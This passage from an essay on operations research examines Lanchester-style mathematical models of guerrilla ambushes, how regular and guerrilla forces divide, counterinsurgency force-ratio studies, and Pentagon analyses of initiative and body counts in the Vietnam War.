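A smaller regular force needs to recover sooner because it has a smaller lead in numbers. Once both sides can aim, the larger surviving force wins, so the ambushers have to eliminate that lead before the regulars' shift to aimed fire has gone too far. Fifty guerrillas hitting three regulars per minute need nearly 17 minutes to eliminate a lead of 50, even if they take no losses, and about 8 minutes to eliminate a lead of 25.

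If the two sides start with equal numbers, the ambushers pull ahead in numbers immediately because they are more effective from the first shot. The regulars' effectiveness approaches the ambushers' but never exceeds it, so the regulars cannot catch up. This result assumes that both sides end up equally effective. Regulars with much better weapons or marksmanship could still win, but Schaffer did not include this case in these runs.

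Discipline among the regulars matters almost as much as γ. If one of them deserts or surrenders for every two who are hit, 100 regulars typically need to recover 40 per cent within 5 minutes, as fast as 75 perfectly disciplined men would need to. Desertion among the ambushers after the tenth minute usually affects only the length of the fight. But in one close case, raising c_G from 0.5 to 1 turned a guerrilla victory after 69.5 minutes into a defeat after 36.

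From these runs, Schaffer concludes that a well-prepared ambush usually succeeds against a force 50 per cent larger, and often against one twice as large. Under the mixed law, the same 50 guerrillas could match a much larger force of 500 regulars.

### Supporting fire in an ambush

Supporting weapons might rescue the ambushed side, so Schaffer gave them to 50 regulars facing 50 ambushers. In the first version, the support lasts only two minutes, during which it disables some ambushers and halves the effectiveness of the rest.

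In most cases the fight lasted longer but the ambushers still won. If the ambushers are well spread out, with u = 0.02, two minutes of such fire disables only about 4 per cent of them. At u = 0.2 it disables about a third, but the survivors can still see the regulars, who have barely begun to aim. The regulars won only a few of these fights, and only when they had perfect discipline and recovered quickly.

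When heavier support also arrived after the fifth minute, the regulars could beat ambushers who were close together, though they lost up to 40 per cent of their people. To beat ambushers who were spread out, they again needed perfect discipline and a reasonably quick recovery. One desertion for every two casualties made victory very unlikely.

Schaffer concluded that the regulars should not aim for a short burst of guerrilla casualties. Disabling guerrillas early lowers G, but each remaining guerrilla soon becomes as dangerous as before. If the regulars forced the ambushers to fire blindly too, g would fall for longer, and the regulars would have time to shift to aimed fire before their own numbers fell far.

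### Why leaving early preserves the advantage

Even ambushers who would lose a fight to the finish do most of their damage cheaply at the beginning. Take 100 disciplined regulars who recover at the fastest rate, 40 per cent within 5 minutes, against 50 ambushers. Suppose that c_G is 0.5 after the tenth minute. Stepping through the equations gives these cumulative losses:

| Time since the ambush began | Regulars lost | Guerrillas lost |
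|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 minutes | 15 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 27 | 19 |
| About 14 minutes (end of the fight) | 32 | 50 |

If the guerrillas leave after five minutes, they have disabled 15 regulars and lost 6 of their own 50 people. If they stay to the end, they lose all 50, about 20 of them through the outnumbering term, and disable only 17 more regulars. From about the seventh minute on, they lose more people per minute than the regulars do. As a share of remaining strength, their loss rate exceeds the regulars' sooner, after about three minutes.

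Under the square law, the 100 regulars would destroy 50 equally effective guerrillas and lose only 13 people, fewer than they lose in the first five minutes of the ambush.

Schaffer also concludes that a smaller force can gain from an ambush if it breaks off before the regulars have found cover and learned to aim. The table is based on the assumption that all the guerrillas can leave at once without further loss, which makes withdrawal look easier than it is. In Schaffer's description, they leave gradually, and those who remain fight a rearguard action.

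### How long surprise lasts in practice

These fights last longer than the ones soldiers reported from Vietnam. Huggins (1971), a US Army major who had commanded infantry companies in combat, wrote in *A Simplified Model for the Suppressive Effects of Small Arms Fire* that an ambush lasts several minutes at most. In his account, a well-planned ambush soon destroys the ambushed force, which otherwise escapes from the exposed ground and attacks.

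Australian records show a similar pattern. According to *The Search for Tactical Success in Vietnam*, 57 per cent of patrol contacts lasted five minutes or less, largely because the enemy usually tried to get away. UNSW's *1ATF and the Collapse of Viet Cong Power in Phuoc Tuy Province*, an account of the 1st Australian Task Force, reports that most casualties occurred in the first few seconds and were inflicted by the side that fired first. When the Australians and New Zealanders fired first, they inflicted ten times as many casualties as they suffered. In the run above, by contrast, the regulars suffer only 4 of their 32 losses in the first minute.

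These figures come from patrols of 12 to 24 men rather than a fight between 50 and 100, so they cannot settle the right value of γ. But they suggest that Schaffer spread the effect of surprise over too long a time. In a more realistic version, g would be much larger in the first seconds, and the fight would often end before the regulars could return aimed fire. The shift to the square law would then matter mainly because the threat of it gives the guerrillas a reason to leave.

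Another weakness of the model is that recovery depends only on time, so regulars under heavy, accurate fire learn to aim as quickly as regulars under light fire. Huggins modeled a chance encounter in which both sides can aim, and let each side's rate of fire vary with how much fire the two sides were delivering or receiving. In one version, a force of 8 beat a force of 12 and lost about 5 people, but lost only about 2.5 against a force of 10. A small early advantage grows in such a model because the side under heavier fire shoots back less. In an ambush, Huggins's approach would slow the regulars' recovery when they were doing worst.

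Surprise seems to fade much more slowly in large battles. The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016) describes the method of Trevor Dupuy, who built models of conventional battles from historical data. In his method, complete surprise multiplies a force's combat power by about 2.2, and the effect lasts three days, falling by a third each day. Dupuy set these values by judgement and never validated them against his own data, so they are no better supported than the recovery times in the ambush model.

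Schaffer called his numbers illustrative and warned readers not to take his interpretation of them literally, since exposure and accuracy also vary with range and with whether a side is attacking or defending. He thought the models could help with limited questions, such as whether the casualties each side claimed to have inflicted were believable. He did not think they could predict how an insurgency would end, because they leave out terror, politics and social conditions.

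## Dividing forces and the ten-to-one ratio

Schaffer confined his models to single engagements, but Deitchman wanted to explain whole wars. Guerrillas can strike in many places, so a regular army has to split up to guard them all and hunt for the bands that attack them. The two forces never meet at full strength. Deitchman therefore treats the war as a long series of fights between small groups, and its outcome depends on the losses in each fight.

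### Small groups in plain view

In the 1950s Weiss noticed that armies were moving towards small combat groups that operated independently, and he calculated the combined outcome of a series of small fights. In his model, both sides use aimed fire and neither ambushes the other.

Let R and G now stand for everyone each side has in the war. The regulars fight in groups of m and the guerrillas in bands of n. Each fight goes on until one side has nobody left, and the survivors then take on a fresh enemy group. Under the square law, whatever the regulars lose in r times the square of their numbers, the guerrillas lose in g times the square of theirs. Now add up these losses over a series of fights that ends with both sides wiped out. Each group contributes its full starting value exactly once, whether it falls in one fight or over several. A group of regulars is worth rm² and there are R/m of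 them, so the regulars' total is rmR. The guerrillas' total is gnG, and the two sides are evenly matched when

rmR = gnG

or, as a force ratio,

R/G = (g/r) × (n/m)

If each side keeps all its people together, m equals R and n equals G, and the result is the square law. If everyone fights one against one, the result is the linear law.

Suppose the regulars outnumber the guerrillas four to one in the whole war and each regular is twice as effective as a guerrilla. To break even, the guerrillas must fight in groups eight times as large as the regulars' groups (n/m = 8). A band of 80 could destroy 32 patrols of ten regulars one after another, 320 people in all. It would lose little more than one guerrilla to the first patrol. Only 14 guerrillas would be left to fight the last patrol, and the two sides would destroy each other.

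Deitchman thought the assumption about effectiveness was fair, since guerrillas tended to have crude weapons or a few captured ones. But the result did not fit what he knew of such wars, in which guerrillas had often won local fights with equal or smaller numbers. He therefore looked for a tactic that would let them win this way.

### Ambushing the patrols

The tactic he proposed was the ambush. Under the mixed law, destroying a group of m exposed regulars costs the guerrillas rm²/(2g) people. Doing this R/m times costs them rmR/(2g). Setting this total equal to G gives the force ratio at which the two sides exactly use each other up:

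R/G = 2g/(rm)

The formula no longer includes the size of the guerrilla bands, so the guerrillas no longer need large groups. With 2g/r = 320, the value from the two-man ambush, regulars moving in patrols of ten have to outnumber the guerrillas 32 to one overall.

To compare this with Weiss's result, we again assume the guerrillas are half as effective. That lowers 320 to 160 and the ratio to 16 to one. Destroying the same 32 patrols then takes 20 guerrillas instead of 80, and they don't have to attack in strength. If casualties fall at random, a single hidden guerrilla has a 52 per cent chance of outlasting a patrol of ten.

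Deitchman's conclusion was more cautious than these figures. He held that guerrillas who are heavily outnumbered overall can win if both sides split into small groups and the guerrillas outnumber the regulars where they attack. He also held that ambushing greatly reduces the local advantage they need. He thought the regulars could still win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes.

The figures apply only to regulars in the open. A garrison behind earthworks is the hidden side, and the guerrillas who attack it are exposed, as in Brackney's assault. If ten defenders had the same cover as the two ambushers, matching them would take about 57 attackers. In this model, an army can therefore scatter its people among well-covered posts fairly safely, but it runs the greater risk when they travel between posts.

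### What splitting up costs each side

The guerrillas' total losses, rmR/(2g), are proportional to the group size m, so it takes fewer guerrillas to destroy a given number of regulars when the regulars fight in smaller groups. The guerrillas lose 100²/320, or about 31 people, in destroying a single body of 100 regulars. If the same regulars fight in ten separate groups of ten, the guerrillas lose 10²/320 per group, or about 3 people altogether.

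| Arrangement of 100 regulars | Guerrillas needed under the mixed law | Guerrillas needed if both sides can aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 100 | 31 | 100 |
| 2 groups of 50 | 16 | 71 |
| 4 groups of 25 | 8 | 50 |
| 10 groups of 10 | 3 | 32 |
| 20 groups of 5 | 2 | 22 |

The last column is for a single band, equally effective man for man, that meets the groups one at a time. Lanchester's warning against dividing a force applies there too, but splitting into ten groups reduces the guerrillas needed by a factor of only about three, compared with ten under the mixed law. The reduction is larger under the mixed law because a patrol of ten, firing blindly while under aimed fire, has too few rifles and too little time to hit anyone.

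The guerrillas lose an average of 0.3 fighters per patrol, so they would lose no one in most of these ambushes. Modeling casualties as random losses of whole people raises the guerrillas' total losses over the ten patrols only from 3.1 to 3.4.

Dividing the guerrillas has no such effect. The conserved quantity, rR² − 2gG, contains G rather than its square, so each guerrilla lost reduces the square of the regulars' numbers by the same amount, whenever he fights. Suppose 2g/r is 320. If 100 regulars meet 30 guerrillas at once, 20 regulars survive, since 100² − 320 × 30 = 20². If they meet 20 guerrillas first, 60 regulars survive, and a second band of ten reduces the 60 to 20. The guerrillas can therefore attack in whatever numbers they can assemble.

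This holds only if the coefficients stay the same, meaning a small band has as much ground to hide in as a large one. If the hiding area is instead 800 square feet per guerrilla, as in the earlier comparison, a band of 30 can match 379 regulars, while three bands of ten fighting in succession can match only 219.

### Choosing where to fight

A commander who has to divide a force must still decide where to send each part. Slavík and Švígler study this problem for an enemy whose groups are in fixed, known places. The commander assigns all the troops before the fighting starts and can't move them afterwards.

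If x regulars attack a hidden guerrilla band and x is below the break-even force, they lose, but they still disable x²/320 guerrillas on average. Doubling x quadruples these guerrilla losses. Twenty-four regulars attacking one band of two guerrillas disable 1.8 of them, while two parties of twelve attacking two such bands disable 0.9 in total. Slavík and Švígler prove that a commander can maximize enemy losses by sending each target either nobody or exactly the break-even force, except that at most one target gets an amount in between, usually whatever is left over.

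Choosing the targets makes the problem computationally hard. Suppose four bands have break-even forces of 7, 11, 15 and 20 regulars, and each band contains as many guerrillas as its break-even force has regulars. Attacking a band with its break-even force then disables one guerrilla per regular, and a weaker attack disables fewer per regular. A force of 27 can achieve the full rate by attacking the bands that require 7 and 20, but a force of 28 cannot, because no combination of the four numbers adds up to 28.

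Finding the best plan therefore includes the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. With four bands, every combination is easy to try, but each extra band doubles the number of combinations. The allocation problem is NP-hard, which means a method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems.

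This matters less in practice because Slavík and Švígler have an exact method for cases where the size of the force and all the break-even forces are whole numbers. Its running time grows as the size of the force times the square of the number of targets. For 50 targets and 1,000 regulars, that is about 2.5 million basic steps, which an ordinary computer finishes almost instantly.

A commander with a different aim may need a different plan. Suppose 24 regulars can attack either of two bands. One has eight guerrillas in poor cover, with 2g/r = 80 and a break-even force of 25.3. The other is a single guerrilla in better cover, with 2g/r = 320 and a break-even force of 17.9. Against the eight, the regulars disable about seven but lose their whole force. Against the one, they win with 16 survivors. Attacking the eight inflicts the most losses. Attacking the one is better for a commander who wants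 to clear as many places as possible, which means starting with the smallest break-even force and working upwards. It is also better if the commander must commit everybody and wants the most survivors. In that case, the whole force should go to the place with the smallest break-even force.

Guerrillas who choose among exposed patrols also inflict the most losses by concentrating, and picking the targets is again NP-hard. The gain from concentrating is smaller, though. Four guerrillas who ambush one patrol of 40 disable 22 regulars before they fall, while two pairs who each ambush a patrol of 40 disable 18 in total.

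When a commander has to win every fight, the rules for dividing a force differ between the two sides. A commander of regulars should divide them in proportion to the break-even forces. With 150 regulars against bands of two and eight guerrillas in equally good cover, this means sending 50 against the two and 100 against the eight, for a total loss of about 21 regulars, compared with about 24 if 75 go to each. For the guerrillas, any division that wins every fight results in the same total guerrilla losses, because guerrillas beyond the number needed to win do not change how many fall. They don't improve the ratio of losses between the two sides either, whereas each extra regular continues to improve it for the regulars.

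The assumption that a force knows where its enemy is fits guerrillas watching a road much better than regulars searching a forest. Regulars who knew where every band was hiding would also have less need to fire blindly.

### Sixty battles in Italy

All these results depend on losses following the mixed law. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, looked for Lanchester's laws in 60 engagements of the Italian campaign of 1943 and 1944, from Salerno to the advance on Rome. These were conventional battles, most lasting two or three days. She hoped these short battles would fit the equations better than the longer ones others had tested, in which troops spent much of the time not fighting.

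Fain began by repeating D. Willard's analysis of battles fought between 1618 and 1905, which compares the ratio of the two sides' casualties with the ratio of their numbers. If one side is twice as large and both are equally effective, the square law implies that the smaller side loses twice as many people as the larger, while the linear law implies that both lose the same number. On a logarithmic plot, the square law gives a slope of 1 and the linear law a slope of 0. (Fain's article swaps these labels, which doesn't affect the finding.) Real battles mix both kinds of fighting, so their slope should fall between the two.

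Fain's slope was −0.594, well outside the range. Willard's slopes had run from −0.27 to −0.87. Taken at face value, Fain's result means that a force twice the size of its enemy lost about one and a half times as many people as the enemy did. However, the fitted line accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation. One likely reason for the negative slope is that commanders gather large forces for the hardest attacks, and attackers in the open tend to lose heavily.

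She then sorted the battles by the kind of defence and asked which rule better fitted each side's daily losses. For attacks on fortified positions, the attackers' losses fitted the aimed-fire rule and the defenders' losses the area-fire rule. Fain noted that this resembled Deitchman's model. But the pattern was reversed for hasty defences and for prepared positions, even though Brackney derived the mixed law for assaults on prepared positions. In delaying actions, both sides' losses fitted the aimed-fire rule better.

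Fain called these conclusions very tentative and described her criterion for choosing the better fit as subjective. Dividing her 60 battles among four kinds of defence also leaves few in each, and none of the battles came from a guerrilla war. The data contain one hint in favour of the mixed law and a comparable hint against it.

### From ten to one to twenty per thousand

Deitchman estimated the overall force ratios for whole guerrilla wars from the end of the Second World War to 1962, and charted them by whether the regulars had won, the guerrillas had won, or the war was still in progress. The chart suggested that regulars needed to outnumber guerrillas by more than ten to one to win. But there were not many such wars in those seventeen years, and some were unfinished.

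This kind of chart also can't show that numbers decided the result. A weak insurgency has few fighters, which makes the ratio high, and it is likely to lose in any case. The ratio also rises when an army is winning for other reasons, because guerrillas die or go home.

The figure of ten to one was already in circulation. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, traces it to the British campaign against communist guerrillas in Malaya, where it seems to have been accepted without question. Sir Robert Thompson, who served on the British staff there, later said that a journalist had made it up. Richard Clutterbuck, another writer on Malaya, dismissed such ratios in 1966 as "much nonsense" and a dangerous illusion. Even so, Thiel (2011), in *COIN Manpower Ratios*, quotes a 1994 statement that conventional wisdom still required a government to spend ten times the effort of the insurgents.

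Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, took up Clutterbuck's objection and proposed measuring force size by the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. He argued that if the aim is to protect people and cut the insurgents off from their support, the size of the force should depend on the country's population rather than the number of guerrillas. The United States ordinarily has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. India had 5.7 members of the security forces per 1,000 in Punjab during the Sikh insurgency, and Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in both Malaya and Northern Ireland.

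Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that the forces he counted had not always succeeded. The 2006 US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual nevertheless gave 20 per 1,000 inhabitants as a minimum. The ratio depends a good deal on who counts as a member of the force. In Malaya, the figure of 20 includes only the full-time soldiers and police, who numbered about 111,000. Adding the 210,000 members of the Home Guard, not all of whom were armed or active, would raise it to 58. A similar study, McGrath's *Boots on the Ground* (2006), includes a warning that such averages cannot guarantee victory.

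The Iraq war brought money for larger studies. Woodford reviews the work of Chris Lawrence's team at the Dupuy Institute, Andrew Hossack at the British defence ministry's laboratory, Martin Libicki at RAND, and Justine Blaho and Lisa Kaiser at the US Army's Center for Army Analysis. He also covers a second study from that centre, which the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) lists under Goode's name, and a 2011 study by Jeffrey Friedman. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, did similar work for the Pentagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

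| Study | Conflicts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence's team | 109 collected | Governments nearly always won above 10 to 1; at 2 to 1 or less, insurgents had a strong advantage |
| Hossack | 34 | 47% chance of success at 10 to 1, 77% at 100 to 1 |
| Libicki | 89 | Higher ratios favour the government, but not strongly |
| Blaho and Kaiser | 74 | Ratio to insurgents related to outcome; troops per inhabitant not |
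| Goode | 42 | At least 2.8 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, more as violence rises |
| Kneece and colleagues | 41 | 50% chance of success at 16 per 1,000 in the area of fighting, 75% at 40 |
| Friedman | 173 in the starting dataset | No support for 20 per 1,000; going from 5 to 80 per 1,000 in the area of fighting adds less than 15% to the chance of success |

These results do not show a threshold at ten to one. Lawrence's team found that governments with that advantage nearly always won, while Hossack found that they lost slightly more often than not. Hossack's curve has no jump at ten, since each tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same 30 percentage points to the government's chance of winning. In the team's results, the outcome also depended on what the insurgents were fighting for. Against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every time at 5 to 1 or less, lost half the time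 between 6 and 10 to 1, and won three-quarters of the time above that. When an insurgency had only a limited political or ideological basis, the ratio made little difference as long as it favoured the government.

The figures for troops per inhabitant are no more consistent, even though several of the studies used many of the same wars. Blaho and Kaiser, Goode, and Kneece and colleagues all drew their cases from the Center for Army Analysis database, which the Center built from the Dupuy Institute's research. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from definitions. Kneece and colleagues investigated why they had found a clear relationship where others had not. They had counted only people who lived where the fighting took place, treated a campaign as a success if the government avoided military defeat, and scored some wars as indecisive that others scored as losses. Even so, three governments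 in their data lost with more than 50 troops per 1,000 inhabitants.

The data are also disputed. Both Goode and the team at the Institute for Defense Analyses refused to use ratios of troops to insurgents because estimates of insurgent numbers are so unreliable. Woodford, who was associated with the Dupuy Institute, replies that an error of a factor of two would change the ratios without removing the relationship. This defends the general tendency but not any particular ratio, since an estimated ratio of ten to one is really five to one if there are twice as many insurgents as estimated.

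The number of troops an army needs also depends on what it is trying to do. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* reports that foreign forces have needed more troops per inhabitant than governments fighting at home, and that protecting or coercing a population has taken more troops than pursuing the insurgents directly. Foreign campaigns aimed at the population needed fewer troops when they tried to win people over than when they relied on coercion.

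The studies do support the weaker claim that larger government forces are associated with better results. Woodford finds this association in all of them, though their estimates of the benefit differ. The true effect could be stronger than those estimates, because governments are likely to send more troops to wars that are going badly, which would hide some of the benefit.

### Why the mixed law gives no fixed ratio

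Deitchman's equations give no reason to expect one ratio for every war. Suppose the regulars have to patrol N separate districts, with R/N people in each, and the guerrillas ambush the patrols one district at a time. Putting m = R/N into the earlier break-even condition gives

R = √(2gGN/r)

The force required grows with the square root of the number of guerrillas and with the square root of the number of districts. With 2g/r = 320, this gives:

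| Guerrillas | Districts | Regulars needed | Regulars per guerrilla | Regulars per district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 566 | 5.7 | 57 |
| 100 | 50 | 1,265 | 12.6 | 25 |
| 100 | 200 | 2,530 | 25.3 | 13 |
| 400 | 50 | 2,530 | 6.3 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 50 | 5,060 | 3.2 | 101 |

A hundred guerrillas who can strike anywhere in 200 districts require 25 regulars per guerrilla. If the insurgency in 50 districts grows from 100 to 1,600 people, the number of regulars needed per guerrilla falls to a quarter, while the number needed per district rises fourfold. If the number of districts is roughly proportional to the population, then Quinlivan's ratio of troops to population varies, as does Deitchman's ratio of regulars to guerrillas. The requirement is exactly ten to one only when there is about one district for every three guerrillas, and it would also change with better cover or worse marksmanship.

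The formula probably overstates how many regulars a real war would require. It assumes that the guerrillas can destroy one patrol after another without any district sending help, and that they start every fight from cover against regulars in the open.

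## Initiative and tolerance for losses: the war in Vietnam

Initiative is the power to choose when to fight and when to stop. Deitchman's equations have no symbol for it, but his guerrillas need it to start every fight from cover, since regulars who could choose where and when to fight would not walk into ambushes. During the Vietnam War, Pentagon analysts tried to measure which side had the initiative, because the American plan for winning depended on the answer.

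### Why Deitchman and Schaffer built their models

Deitchman was an aeronautical engineer who had spent years testing aircraft in wind tunnels. In 1960 he joined the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that worked for the Pentagon, on a loan he expected to last one year. The next year Congress voted $120 million for "limited war", and Deitchman became executive secretary of the group led by the physicist Luis Alvarez that advised on how to spend the money.

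In *Seymour J. Deitchman Interview*, an oral history, Deitchman (2010) recalls that he did further studies of limited war after his work with this group, and wrote the guerrilla paper after watching the war in Vietnam develop. He mentions no client who asked for it, only that nobody had yet written up a fight between a hidden side and one in the open.

The Alvarez group's report led the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded new military technology, to start Project AGILE. This research programme, aimed mainly at Vietnam, worked on rifles, defoliants, jungle radios and sensors. Deitchman coordinated the Pentagon's counterinsurgency research from October 1963, returned to IDA about two years later, and ran AGILE from late 1966 until 1969.

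Schaffer wrote his 1967 report for AGILE. He hoped to use his models to check casualty claims, which both sides used as propaganda, and to judge new equipment. He preferred suppressing the ambushers' fire to causing quick casualties, so he criticised the quick-reaction weapons then under study for ambushed troops and suggested replacing fragmentation grenades with tear gas.

Deitchman had already backed a weapon of the kind Schaffer criticised, a mine mounted on the side of a truck that blasted metal pellets at ambushers. The American command in Vietnam had asked for it informally but then refused it because nobody had filed a formal requirement. Deitchman got the command to set up an office for filing requirements, and thought this might have been the most important thing he did in that job.

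There is no evidence that either model influenced a decision about the war. Deitchman remembers hearing that operations researchers considered his paper a classic, but he says other work from those years reached the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. His answer to whether AGILE's research affected policy was "not much" on the social and political side. The Pentagon studies of initiative used counts and correlations, not Lanchester's equations.

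### Who started the fights

From 1967 to 1972 the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office circulated a regular report on the war, with about 350 copies of each issue. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints every article, along with some of the objections readers sent.

For a May 1967 article, the analysts sorted 56 fights from 1966 by how each one began, using detailed accounts compiled by S. L. A. Marshall and F. J. West. Each fight involved at least a platoon, a unit of a few dozen men. Two years later, they did the same with 68 fights described by US Army historians.

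| How the fight began | 1966 | October 1966 to May 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Communist forces attacked a US defensive position | 17 | 22 |
| Communist forces ambushed a moving US unit | 13 | 8 |
| Communist forces attacked US troops landing by helicopter | 7 | 2 |
| A US unit was surprised by dug-in communist forces | 7 | 14 |
| A US unit attacked a position it knew about | 3 | 15 |
| A US unit laid an ambush | 5 | 5 |
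| Neither side had the initiative | 4 | 2 |

The analysts credited the communist forces with the initiative in the first four rows, which make up 79 per cent of the first sample and 68 per cent of the second. Including the fourth row is debatable, because the Americans were advancing and the defenders had only chosen to stay. Without it, the shares fall to 66 and 47 per cent. A separate Army study of fights in late 1965 and early 1966 found that the enemy fired first in 88 per cent, and an unpublished study of 165 engagements put the figure at 73 per cent.

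None of these was a random sample of the war. Historians tend to write up notable battles, and the fights in the 1969 study killed an average of 7.1 Americans each, compared with 2.2 per contact in the region around Saigon. The method would miss many small actions that guerrillas could break off within minutes.

American losses depended heavily on how a fight began. In the 1969 study, US units suffered 5.9 deaths per company when the communist forces had the initiative and 2.2 when the Americans had it. Only 8 of the 68 fights were ambushes, but they accounted for a third of the American dead.

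In Deitchman's model, a few hidden men destroy a larger force, but in these ambushes the ambushers usually had the larger force, with an average of about 138 men against 99. More than three of them reportedly died for every American killed. The analysts attributed most communist deaths to artillery and aircraft, which the mixed law does not include, rather than to rifles. That support was least effective in the first few moments, when most American casualties occurred. Artillery fired in only three of the eight ambushes, but aircraft arrived in seven.

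### Attrition against an enemy who sets the pace

The United States would not invade North Vietnam or launch a large ground offensive into Laos, so its commanders hoped to win by attrition, killing communist troops in South Vietnam faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the southern insurgents, could replace them. The first phase of the plan was to stem the communist advance by the middle of 1966, according to the memoirs of the American commander, General William Westmoreland, cited in The VVA Veteran.

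Suppose the communist forces can replace 6,000 people a month and lose 60 in an average fight. They can then fight 100 times a month without shrinking. If better American weapons double their losses per fight, they can cut back to 50 fights a month and still lose only 6,000 people. The Americans then face fewer attacks, but they do not wear the enemy down unless they can force the communists to fight more than 50 times a month.

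In September 1968 Pentagon analysts tested which side controlled the losses, using monthly figures from January 1966 to the middle of 1968. If the Americans and their allies had the initiative, deaths on both sides should have risen and fallen with allied operations. Instead they followed the number of communist attacks, which accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in communist deaths and 87 per cent in American deaths. The number of large allied operations had almost no relationship to either side's deaths, although the number of days that allied battalions spent on operations had a moderate one.

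The pattern did not hold in II Corps, the region that included most of the central highlands. Communist attacks there had almost no relationship to American deaths, and the analysts suggested that neither side had the initiative.

The Army's staff objected that the two measures of activity were not comparable, because a large allied operation counted once even if it led to a dozen fights, while each communist attack counted separately. The staff also argued that a force did not have the initiative if it used its freedom mainly to avoid combat. The analysts replied that in a long guerrilla war, an army that can limit its losses can outlast an opponent it cannot defeat.

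The Army's first objection is serious, and the analysts' own equation had a related problem. For attacks alone to explain most of the communist deaths, each large attack would have had to kill 206 of the attackers and each small one 30. The analysts therefore supposed that in months when communist forces attacked more, they also stood and fought more often when allied units came looking for them. This is plausible, but the monthly totals could not confirm it. The accounts of individual fights are better evidence of who chose to fight.

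American commanders described the same period very differently. A military assessment in the *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c* claims that US forces went fully on the offensive in 1967 and that better intelligence let them pre-empt enemy moves. A follow-up study of January 1970 in Thayer's collection found that the balance shifted only after the communist offensives of 1968. American forces had by then gained moderate control over deaths on both sides, while the communist forces could still limit their own losses but had almost lost the ability to raise American ones.

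Deitchman had trouble accepting such evidence. When he was at ARPA, the operations researcher Alfred Blumstein told him that the number of enemy-initiated incidents showed the communist forces had recovered from the American escalation. Deitchman gave him ten reasons why this could not be right. Looking back, Deitchman thought that Blumstein had been right and that he himself had been "captured" by the system he worked in.

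### Counting the dead

Attrition also required the Americans to know how many people they had killed and how many were left. They estimated the number killed mainly from the body count, the number of enemy dead that troops reported finding after a fight. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, describes heavy pressure on commanders to report high counts, on which their promotion could depend. Some counted dead civilians as soldiers, and others invented the figure. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled superiors telling him to make up a number.

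The headquarters in Saigon then added 28 people for every 100 known dead, and 35 by 1967, to allow for wounded men who later died or never returned to duty.

Total communist losses may still have been as high as the official figures. Artillery and bombs killed people in places that nobody inspected afterwards, disease killed others, and retreating units carried away some of their dead. *The War in Numbers* concludes that these uncounted deaths roughly balanced the invented ones, or perhaps exceeded them. Even if these two large errors cancel in the total, the official figures are a poor guide to losses in any one battle or month.

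The estimates of enemy strength were worse. The official figure for guerrillas and militia stayed at 112,760 from May 1966 to October 1967. By the summer of 1967, the lowest totals that intelligence analysts could defend were well over 400,000, but the press had been given 297,000. Westmoreland and his deputy worried about the reaction to a higher figure and proposed leaving out the militia. The published total fell to about 236,000 in October, after the headquarters dropped the militia and political organisers from the count.

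An invented fight illustrates Schaffer's proposed check on casualty claims. Under the mixed law, regulars whose number falls from R₀ to R will have disabled r(R₀² − R²)/(2g) guerrillas. If 100 regulars lose 10 and 2g/r is 320, as in the two-man ambush, they should have disabled about 6, so a claim of 60 would look absurd. But the estimate would rise to 24 if the guerrillas' hiding place were a quarter of the assumed size, and fall to 1.5 if it were four times that size. The check could therefore expose a wild claim but not a moderate exaggeration, and a single air strike would make it useless.

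### When one side can stand more losses

So far each side in the mixed law has fought to the last person. To add breakpoints, let f_R be the fraction of the regulars' initial strength at which they quit, and f_G the same for the guerrillas. If the regulars lose, they end the fight with f_R R₀ people, and if the guerrillas lose, they end it with f_G G₀. The fight is balanced when both sides reach their breakpoints together. Since rR² − 2gG stays constant, this happens when

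r(R₀² − f_R²R₀²) = 2g(G₀ − f_G G₀)

The guerrillas therefore win if

R₀²/G₀ < (2g/r) × (1 − f_G)/(1 − f_R²)

If the regulars quit after losing 10 per cent of their people and the guerrillas after losing half, then f_R is 0.9, f_G is 0.5, and the last fraction is 0.5/0.19, or 2.63. The square root of this is 1.62, so the break-even force of regulars is 62 per cent larger than in a fight to the finish. The table applies the formula to eight guerrillas hiding in 1,600 square feet.

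| Regulars quit after losing | Guerrillas quit after losing | Regulars matched by 8 guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 51 |
| 10% | 50% | 82 |
| 50% | 50% | 41 |
| 10% | 10% | 37 |
| 50% | 10% | 18 |

If both sides stop fighting after losing the same percentage of their forces, the regulars benefit, because guerrillas in a balanced fight lose people at twice the regulars' percentage rate and so reach that breakpoint first. Breakpoints help the guerrillas only if they can tolerate considerably heavier losses than the regulars.

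The Vietnam figures make the 10 and 50 per cent case look reasonable but do not establish it. In the 1969 study, ambushes and contested helicopter landings killed 10 to 20 per cent of the Americans involved, while communist units typically lost a third to a half of their people in a fight. But these are the losses that units suffered, and many of those units had not reached the point of quitting.

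Over a whole war, breakpoints can matter even more. In the earlier model of guerrillas who ambush one patrol after another, the guerrillas' total losses are proportional to the number of patrols they destroy. If the army gives up after losing 10 per cent of its people and the guerrillas after losing half, the guerrillas need to destroy only a tenth of the patrols and can lose half their force doing it. The overall force ratio they can withstand therefore rises by a factor of five. With patrols of ten and 2g/r = 320, it rises from 32:1 to 160:1. This assumes that neither side replaces its losses, which was far from true in Vietnam.

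A breakpoint also has a different meaning for a side that has the initiative. Guerrillas who do the damage they intended and leave an ambush after five minutes have "lost" according to the formula because they quit first, though they may be satisfied with the result.

### Targeting and room to fight

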